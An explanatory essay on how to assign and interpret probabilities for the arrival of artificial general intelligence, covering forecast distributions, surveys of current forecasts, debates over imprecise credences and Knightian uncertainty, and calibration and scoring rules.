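# Assigning probabilities to the arrival of AGI, and what scaling arguments can contribute

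## What a probability of AGI refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows what it would take to build, and people disagree about whether it already exists. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the leading models already qualified as AGI. Ord sets the bar a bit higher. Research groups, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish dates for AGI's arrival, often with a probability, and governments and funders have to decide how much weight to give them.

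Many of those dates rest on a scaling argument. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and models have tended to improve as developers use more of it. A *scaling argument* uses the way performance grows with inputs such as compute and data to draw a conclusion about whether or when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, turned one into a calculator called the Direct Approach. It uses scaling laws (fitted formulas that give a model's prediction error from its size, data or compute) to estimate how much compute "transformative" AI would need, then extrapolates past trends to project when developers will have that much. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs give a median arrival year of 2036 and a 70% probability of arrival by 2050. Epoch's staff do not present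 these figures as their overall view.

Nobody knows what AGI requires, so it is unclear what could justify a number like that 70%. It is also unclear what the evidence on scaling would have to show to support a date. To answer either question, we first need to be clear about what the number is a probability of.

### Credences spread over years

A *credence* is a degree of belief, stated as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is a little more than twice as likely as a dry day. For an event that might come in any year, a forecaster needs a probability distribution over arrival years, which divides a total credence of 1 among the candidate years and "never". F(t) is the credence that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. It rises with t, and levels off below 1 if the forecaster thinks AGI may never come.

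Several shorter figures come out of such a distribution. The *mode* is the year with the largest share of the credence. The *median* is the first year in which F reaches 0.5. The *80% interval* runs from the year in which F reaches 0.1 to the year in which it reaches 0.9, so that a 10% chance remains on either side. The *hazard rate* is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before:

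h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)]

If a forecaster puts the hazard rate at 5% in every year from now on, the mode is the first year, because each later year gets 5% of a smaller remaining probability. The median falls in the fourteenth year, and the 80% interval runs from the third year to the forty-fifth. The forecaster could truthfully say both that next year is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and that AGI is probably more than a decade away.

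Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way. Ord reproduces a forecast made earlier in 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It gives a probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

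Ord also divides his distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The hazard rate for each term is its share divided by the probability that AGI has not arrived before the term begins. That gives 28% for what remains of the current term, 35/72 or about 49% for the next, and 13/37 or about 35% for the term that begins in 2033. Averaged over four years, the 49% is roughly 15% a year and the 35% roughly 10% a year. Someone with these credences who reached 2033 without AGI would therefore think it less likely to arrive in the coming year than they did in 2030, presumably because the wait would suggest that something was harder than they had supposed.

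Confusing the mode with the median has affected how people read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. By then, Ord complains, many news outlets had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. He expects people to hold the date against the forecasters once 2027 has passed. He thinks most listeners take a named year as a deadline, though academics may hope they take it as a median.

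### Fixing the event

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because experts use "AGI" in such different ways. The vaguer phrase at least prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" Forecasts depend heavily on the answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

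This 69-year gap within one survey seems odd, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation fits the survey's wording poorly, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, one for tasks and the other for occupations. At least part of the gap probably comes from the phrasing alone. Sarma and colleagues also note that a change of framing can move the estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

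Their broader distinction between capability, deployment and societal transformation is still the right one. A capability forecast, such as Kokotajlo's distribution, is about when some system, somewhere, can do the work. A deployment forecast is about when people put such systems to work, which also depends on price, availability, law and habit. Forecasts of societal transformation are about the effects. Ord's distribution is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He picks this threshold because plans made now should ideally have their effect before it is reached.

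The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its panel a definition that covers both capability and deployment. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. A model that matched top experts at everything, but cost ten times a professional's wage and was never released, would meet Kokotajlo's definition but not the panel's. Some delay between capability and release already exists. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic,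 and the models responsible were unreleased internal ones.

Capability targets also differ from one another. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this was mid-2028. This target is narrower than matching experts at virtually everything, and a reader who sees only "Kokotajlo: 2028" cannot tell which of the two he meant. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by "timelines", including the date by which everyone is dead and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events.

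Company forecasts also need a precise definition of the event they predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and formerly of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord cites the two as the short and long ends of the debate. They surely disagree, but they are forecasting different events. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out a version of the prediction precise enough to turn out false before arguing that it probably would.

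A forecast also depends on conditions that the forecasters may not have settled. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted in August that they had never been clear on whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. Their dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government that expects to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates than theirs, even if it accepts every technical judgment behind them.

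### Forecasts as of November 2026

The most recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new dates on 10 November. Four of the other rows in the table come from secondary sources. Sarma and colleagues report both medians from the 2023 survey of researchers. The figures for Metaculus, a platform that pools the predictions of nearly 2,000 contributors on this question, come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). These figures warrant some caution because the same article gives the median of the 2023 researcher survey as 2040 instead of 2047. The Indian Express reported OpenAI's target in November.

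| Forecast and date | Event | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals across non-physical occupations, at no more than 5 times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | The medians assume that it happens before 2100 |
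| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
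| Metaculus, as TechBullion reported in April 2026 | "AGI", with no definition beside the figures | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None stated |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023, as Sarma and colleagues report | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| The same survey | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 | The same |
| Ord, in Forethought, 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | None stated |
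| OpenAI, as The Indian Express reported in November 2026 | An AI researcher that can further progress on deep learning and alignment | By March 2028 | A target, with no probability |

The panel's 2050 is the median arrival year if AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The conditional probabilities are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional ones are about 20%, 40% and 60%, and the year of even odds falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These unconditional figures are approximate because multiplying the medians of two questions need not reproduce what any one panelist believes. The panelists are also forecasting whether most of them will agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could come later than AGI itself.

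The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the distribution that Ord reproduced, Kokotajlo gave expert-level AI about a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027; the group now gives 35–65%. Lifland and colleagues name the report as their biggest single source, but outsiders can check only part of it. It opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks the change goes in the right direction but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

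Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, drew a more dramatic conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Readers can't derive a credence from this claim without first assigning a probability to the acceleration compounding.

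Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, and so does timing, since the panel answered six months before METR published. These are unlikely to explain all of it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition.

OpenAI's entry differs because it is a target. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called March 2028 an "internal goal" and said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of an article in The Guardian. A company can sensibly aim for a date it thinks it will probably miss, so the target does not show what probability anyone at OpenAI assigns to meeting it.

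## The difference between ignorance and a credence

Someone whose median is 2030 and someone whose median is 2100 can both truthfully say they don't know when AGI will arrive, so admitting ignorance doesn't determine a probability distribution. Spreading credence evenly doesn't determine one either, because an even spread over years and an even spread over the amounts of compute AGI might need give different medians.

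People who admit ignorance about when AGI will arrive can still have reason to give a probability, because they still have to act. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on preparations that would save it $1 billion if AGI arrives within five years and would achieve nothing otherwise. The expected savings exceed the cost if the probability of AGI within five years is above 1%. An official who rejects the proposal because "nobody knows" makes the same choice as someone with a credence below 1%. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether the official therefore has such a credence, or ought to have any precise credence.

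### Knight and Keynes on unmeasurable uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A fire insurer faces risk. It can't tell which house will burn, but its records show roughly what share burn each year. Uncertainty, which economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*, applies when a situation is so unlike others that there are no similar cases to count. The arrival of AGI looks like a clear example, since it will happen at most once and we have no records of how long other civilizations took to develop it.

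John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also from 1921. He thought of probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains that he denied that every such relation has a numerical value. He doubted that people can always even rank probabilities. In 1937 he wrote that there was no basis for calculating the probability of a new invention becoming obsolete, or of a given copper price twenty years ahead. He acknowledged that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had done the calculation.

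A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in, can accept most of this. Knight's point is about frequencies, and a credence doesn't have to be based on a frequency. Someone can grant that no records bear on whether AGI will arrive by 2040 and still have a credence of 0.4 that it will. To challenge the Bayesian, Knight's followers need a case in which unmeasurable uncertainty changes what a sensible person would choose, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed one in 1961.

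### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you can bet on its color for a prize of $100.

| Bet wins if the ball is | Winning balls |
|---|---|
| Red | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and many of the same people prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each choice seems reasonable, because each favors the bet with a known number of winning balls. But no single probability for black can justify both. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). Risk aversion can't justify both choices either, because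 every bet has the same two outcomes, $100 or nothing, so anyone who wants the $100 should choose the bet more likely to pay it.

Someone might prefer betting on a fair coin to betting that AGI will arrive by 2040, and also prefer the coin to betting that AGI will *not* arrive by 2040. No precise credence in AGI arriving by 2040 fits both preferences, because the first requires a credence below 0.5 and the second requires one above 0.5.

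Ellsberg thought people could choose this way without making a mistake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa disagreed. He argued that a player who is free to choose between black and yellow can toss a fair coin, then bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mixture in the urn, the chance of winning is half the black share plus half the yellow share, which is half of 60/90, or 1/3. That equals the chance of drawing red, so the coin toss stops the unknown proportion from affecting the player's chance of winning. The argument is weaker if the experimenter has chosen black in advance, since a suspicious player might wonder why.

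### One number or a range

The betting argument for precise credences goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Your credence that AGI will arrive by 2040 is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it does. If your prices break the rules of probability, someone can take money from you whatever happens. Suppose you would pay 60 cents for this ticket and also 60 cents for one that pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040. A bookmaker can sell you both for $1.20, and because exactly one will pay out, you are certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

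This is a good reason to make your prices consistent, but it assumes you have a single price at which you would both buy and sell. If you instead buy at 20 cents or less, sell at 60 cents or more, and decline to trade in between, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from you. The statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as the highest price at which a person will buy and the lowest at which they will sell.

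An *imprecise credence* is a range or set of probabilities held in place of a single number. Formally, it is a set of probability functions, and the range for any claim runs from the lowest probability they assign it to the highest. *Imprecise Probabilities*, a survey chapter, describes the philosopher Richard Bradley's picture of the set as a group of avatars, each with precise opinions. Someone whose avatars give AGI by 2040 probabilities from 20% to 60% has no opinion about which avatar is right.

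The main argument for using a range of probabilities is that thin evidence doesn't justify a single number. Vallinder reports in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the philosopher James Joyce thinks evidence is rarely rich enough for a precise credence. In 1854 George Boole thought it would be "unphilosophical" to put the strength of an expectation on a numerical scale, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Isaac Levi, who also defended ranges, wanted a way to represent suspended judgment. A credence of exactly 0.5 in AGI by 2040 is a definite opinion, the same one most people have about a fair coin landing heads, and someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive may not share it.

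A choice between two bets can distinguish ignorance from a credence of 0.5. One bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040. A person whose credence in AGI by 2040 is exactly 0.5 is indifferent between them, so raising either prize to $101 should make that person prefer the bet with the larger prize. Many people who can't choose between the original bets still can't choose after the extra dollar. Representing their uncertainty as a range of probabilities explains this, because a dollar is too little to make one bet better at every probability in the range.

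Giving only one end of a range makes it less informative. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, with moderate robustness, and at least a 1% chance, with high robustness. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to giving only the lower bound. "At least 10%" is consistent with a credence of 15% or 90%, and readers will probably remember the 10%. The commenter also worried more broadly that writers in the effective altruism movement habitually understated such probabilities in public.

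### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga makes the best-known argument against giving a range instead of a single probability in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have a precise credence that the next item will be toothpaste, even though having one seems absurd.

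His argument uses two bets, which work just as well for AGI by 2040. The first loses $10 if AGI arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if AGI arrives and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know you will be offered both, one right after the other. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

With a precise credence p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, which is positive if p is below 0.6. The second is worth 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every value of p satisfies at least one condition, so everyone with a precise credence takes at least one bet. If your credence instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. If a range permits you to refuse any bet that has a negative average value at some credence in that range, you may refuse the first and then the second, passing up the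 certain $5 you would have gained by taking both.

Elga argues against the obvious repair, a rule that you may refuse either bet but not both. In his example, Sally has imprecise credences and cares only about the average number of dollars she will get. Once she has refused the first bet, she is in the same position with respect to the second as if nobody had offered her the first. If she could reasonably have refused the second bet in that case, it is hard to see why she can't refuse it now.

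Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler finds that at least one version of the imprecise view, but not all, satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. Sally's mistake, if it is one, is also milder than that of a Dutch book victim, because she ends up with exactly as much money as she started with.

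Betting on the midpoint of the range doesn't solve the problem. Elga originally wrote that this rule makes people bet as if they had precise credences, which would make the range unnecessary. In a later list of corrections, he credits Sarah Moss with showing that someone following the rule can bet in ways that no rational person with precise credences would, which he considers worse.

*Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post by Vasco Grilo about Elga's paper, continues the dispute and sides with Elga. Grilo isn't worried by the argument that we know too little about the long-run effects of our actions for impartial altruism ever to favor one action over another, because that argument relies on imprecise credences. For many decisions about AGI, it matters less whether credences are sharp, because the difference affects a decision only when the threshold for acting falls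 inside the imprecise range. The official with the $10 million proposal, for example, should accept it with a credence of 20%, and also with a credence that runs from 10% to 50%.

### Ranges that never narrow

If thin evidence justifies a range, it might seem that someone with no evidence should include every possible prior in the set. Such a person would never learn anything. Take a coin of unknown bias. A common family of priors treats the forecaster as having already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After n tosses that all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

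(a + n) / (a + b + n)

With a = 1 and b = 1, a hundred heads in a row raise the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 99%. With a = 1 and b = 10,000, the same hundred heads raise it only to 1%. For any number of heads, some value of b is large enough to keep the probability near 0, and a set of all priors includes that value. The range of probabilities for the next toss is therefore still 0 to 1 after a million tosses.

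Philosophers call this *belief inertia*, and an all-inclusive set of priors about AGI would produce a severe case of it. The set would include the prior of a forecaster who reads each year of progress as a sign that only the hard problems are left, and that of another who reads every setback as a sign that the breakthrough is near. Vallinder argues that inertia affects far more cases than people had realized, and is hard to avoid without giving up the original reason for using ranges.

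Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, answers that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. A method of Walley's shows how this is possible. Suppose the set contains only priors in which a and b add up to 2. Before any tosses the range for heads is still 0 to 1, so the forecaster starts out as ignorant as before. After a hundred heads the range is 98% to 100%. But someone had to choose the 2. A larger number makes the forecaster learn more slowly, and ignorance gives no basis for deciding how large it should be. People who adopt ranges to avoid an arbitrary number therefore still have to choose one later, although its effect shrinks as evidence comes in.

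Ranges can also widen when people learn something. Suppose you give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and have a credence of 0 to 1 in an unrelated claim. The coin has already landed, and a reliable friend tells you only that it shows heads if and only if the claim is true. Either the coin shows heads and the claim is true, or neither is the case, so your credence in heads goes from 50% to the full range of 0 to 1. This is called *dilation*, and it seems odd that learning a true and relevant fact could leave you with less of an opinion about the coin. Bradley's doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty defends imprecise credences against this objection too. It illustrates why the subject matters with flood defenses, which engineers have to design before anyone knows how the pattern of floods will change.

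### Whether reasonable people have to agree

Another objection to giving probabilities for AGI is that they are not *canonical*. A probability is canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence, all arrive at roughly the same value. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even if no asteroid of that size has hit before, because each new observation of its orbit brings astronomers closer to the same answer. According to the objection, unprecedented events such as an AI catastrophe lack canonical probabilities because the evidence so far fits the rival frameworks equally well.

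Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Suppose one hypothesis is that present methods lead to AGI around 2030, and the other is that they stall and AGI arrives around 2060. Both predict rapid progress up to 2026. If the record of progress is only 1.1 times as likely on the first hypothesis, someone who began with 80% in it moves to 81%, and someone who began with 20% moves to 22%. More evidence of the same kind would bring them together very slowly. The two may also disagree about which hypothesis a piece of evidence supports. If a report finds that AI has sped up research, one might see the start of a compounding process, while the other might see the automation of the easy parts.

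The claim is somewhat plausible for AGI. Sarma and colleagues made a similar observation about people who have the same training and data but disagree about timelines. Critics reply that strong evidence is common, and that an ideal reasoner could learn a lot about AI from what is already known about algorithms, economics and institutions. They point out that aliens whose planet had never been hit by anything could still work out what a moon-sized object heading for it would do. Defenders answer that the aliens know the mechanism, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI.

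The objection is weaker for arrival dates than for catastrophes, because a forecast spread over years gives a probability for each year. If the first hypothesis gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and the second gives 5%, then reaching 2031 without AGI has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, and the person who began with 80% in the first hypothesis falls to 68%. Such evidence may come too late for decisions that people have to make now, so defenders of the objection suggest that people with rival hypotheses agree in advance on some earlier observable event and on how it would change each person's credences.

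A related position, sometimes called a Knightian norm, is that people should withhold precise probabilities when they have no adequate model. History provides some support for this. In 1826, Charles Babbage had begun work on a mechanical calculator, but nobody could have listed public-key cryptography or neural networks among the possible developments in computer science over the next 200 years. Probabilities have to add up to 1 over a list of possibilities, and a forecaster in 1826 could not have listed most of them.

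The person in 1826 could still have given a credence to something coarser, such as machines taking over most of the arithmetic then done by clerks. Forecasters of AGI are in that position today, because they can describe AGI well enough to recognize it even if they can't list the ways of getting there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes a similar distinction in his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He thinks people in 1988 could have predicted that AGI would come eventually, because people kept working on the problem and human brains prove that it has a solution, but he doesn't think anybody could have predicted the date. The 1826 example is a good reason to leave room for routes to AGI that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't justify having no view about how likely AGI is by 2040.

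Neither objection removes the need to choose. If two officials have irreconcilable priors, each still has to accept or reject the $10 million proposal. Yudkowsky thinks naming particular years harms his thinking, and says he has never tried to produce a median. But he concedes that his behavior seems to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050, and that he must be acting incoherently if he doesn't act as though he has one.

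### Whether doubt moves the median later

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali argues that forecasters who doubt their own reasoning should move their median for AGI later. A forecaster with an early median puts more probability on each year than one with a late median, so the early forecaster's distribution has lower *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An even spread over n years has an entropy of log₂ n bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 years and 5.9 for 60. Humbali reasons that doubt should make a forecaster less confident, that less confidence means more entropy, and that more entropy means a later median. Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky, to the extent that he might be wrong, should move toward the 2050 median of a report from Open Philanthropy.

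Yudkowsky answers that the argument proves too much. Our species seems to have needed at least 50,000 years to get this far, so a forecaster could claim that AGI is probably about another 50,000 years away. That distribution has far more entropy than one with a median of 2050. It also implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years (98.6% if the hazard rate is constant). Humbali admits that this would be overconfident, although by the entropy argument it is the humbler view.

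Humbali then tries to settle on a median of 30 years. A later median, he says, would amount to declaring that AGI probably won't come in the next 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will. But this is neutral only about a single date, which he picked himself. The same reasoning would give a median of 10 years if he had picked 10, or 100 if he had picked 100. Being neutral about every date at once would require F(t) to equal 0.5 for all of them, with half the credence on AGI arriving immediately and half on its never arriving.

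Doubt can widen a distribution without moving its median. Suppose a forecaster's median for the arrival of AGI is 10 years away, with an 80% interval from 5 to 20 years, and the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The forecaster then loses confidence and widens the interval to 2.5 to 40 years, keeping the median at 10. The average wait rises from about 12 years to 18. But the probability of arrival within three years also rises, from about 1% to 13%, so a person planning for early arrival should be more worried after losing confidence in the forecast.

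Doubt should move a forecaster's median only if there is reason to expect errors in one direction. Yudkowsky says he moves his own dates a little later because he has noticed that events take longer than his intuitions suggest. This pattern in his past errors would justify the adjustment even if he felt confident. Humbali could have made a respectable argument for moving the median by giving evidence that the Open Philanthropy report was likely to be right, since a forecaster who gives some weight to another model should move toward its estimate. Instead, he treats the report's median as the default for everyone who doubts their own judgment.

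### Whether doubt guarantees a minimum

Others treat ignorance as a reason to assign at least a small probability to early arrival. Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that artificial superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, is only a matter of time and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. He says reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. He thinks 1% is enough to justify urgent research and precautions because human survival could be at stake.

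A minimum of 1% in five years looks very modest. It implies a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year, and if that rate never rose, the median arrival would be about 345 years away. Anyone who assigns a lower probability has to be more than 99% sure that superintelligence won't arrive by early 2031, which seems like a lot of confidence for someone who claims not to know.

A probability of 1% is a claim that needs evidence, and doubt alone is not enough. If being unable to rule out AGI's arrival in a five-year period justified giving that period 1%, every five-year period would get 1%, and the next 500 years would use up all the probability. More than a hundred incompatible outcomes can't each have a probability of at least 1%, however little anyone knows about them, so most of the detailed claims one could make about the next century must have tiny probabilities. Small probabilities also multiply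 when an argument depends on several of them. If the case for a project relies on a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, a 1% chance that it would then escape control, and a 1% chance that the project would prevent this, the project has a one in a million chance of making the difference.

One critic of Chappell's argument starts from the opposite prior, giving any decade far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and sees little evidence for raising that figure. The critic compares the present with 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. Luigi Menabrea, whose article she translated, had written excitedly about machines that carry out the conceptions of intelligence. Lovelace warned against exaggerating the machine's powers, and the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later.

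Chappell replies that superintelligence is disproportionately likely in decades that have already seen extraordinary and surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon. Lovelace's contemporaries should perhaps have given their own decade better odds than an arbitrary one, while still expecting to hit an obstacle. This argument is much better than the appeal to uncertainty because it rests on what is different about the next five years. On the same grounds, 1% seems too low for AGI. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose dates are among the latest in current forecasts, implied roughly a 20% chance by 2039 on a demanding definition. Someone who rejects all these forecasts needs reasons to think that so many informed people are wrong.

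### Whether doubt is a reason to expect nothing

The official who rejected the $10 million proposal because "nobody knows" made a mistake that is probably more common than Humbali's or Chappell's. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander named it the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. People make this mistake about AGI when they say that its arrival is unpredictable and then plan as though it won't arrive. The official's decision required being over 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next five years, and someone who has no idea when it will arrive has no grounds for that confidence.

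Chappell complains that philosophers who dismiss the risks of AI often don't say clearly whether they think the probability is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. The official should clarify this too. Believing that the probability is below 1% requires evidence, just as believing that it is above 1% does. Someone who thinks the probability is higher but opposes the spending needs a different argument, perhaps that the preparations wouldn't work or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

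In his dialogue, Yudkowsky draws a practical conclusion from not knowing when AGI will arrive. He expects no useful information about the timing until shortly before it happens, so he advises people with no special knowledge to adopt policies that would work with two years of warning or less.

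## Whether a credence about AGI can be calibrated

A forecaster who assigns a 40% credence to AGI by 2040 has given a definite number, but others need to know whether to trust it. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent claims, about 14 of them should come true.

If a calibrated forecaster assigns 70% to each of 20 independent claims, the expected number that come true is 14. The standard deviation is √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2, so neither 12 nor 16 would be surprising. But 12 is also the expected total for an overconfident forecaster whose 70% claims come true only 60% of the time, and that forecaster will get 14 or more right about a quarter of the time. A total of exactly 14 is only about 1.5 times as likely at a true rate of 70% as at 60%. Telling the two rates apart with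 a 5% chance of error in either direction would take about 240 independent claims.

### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* assigns a numerical score to a forecast once the outcome is known. The *Brier score* is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules.

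| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 9% | 0.83 | 0.008 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The Brier score never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic score for giving 0% to something that then happens is infinite. Both rules are *proper*, which means that you get the best score on average by reporting what you believe. Suppose your credence is 0.7 and you report f. Your expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is lowest at f = 0.7. If the score were simply the gap between f and the outcome x (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4f, and you would do best by claiming to be certain.

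A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score can be split into calibration, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and *refinement*, which is low when a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. The rain forecaster scores 0 on calibration and 0.21 on refinement.

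### What one event can show

A distribution over arrival years contains many probabilities, such as 10% for AGI by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2050. A single arrival date settles all three, so they don't count as separate tests of the forecaster's calibration. One outcome also can't refute a credence other than 0 or 1. If AGI arrives in 2029, for example, that is consistent with a 10% chance of arrival by 2030.

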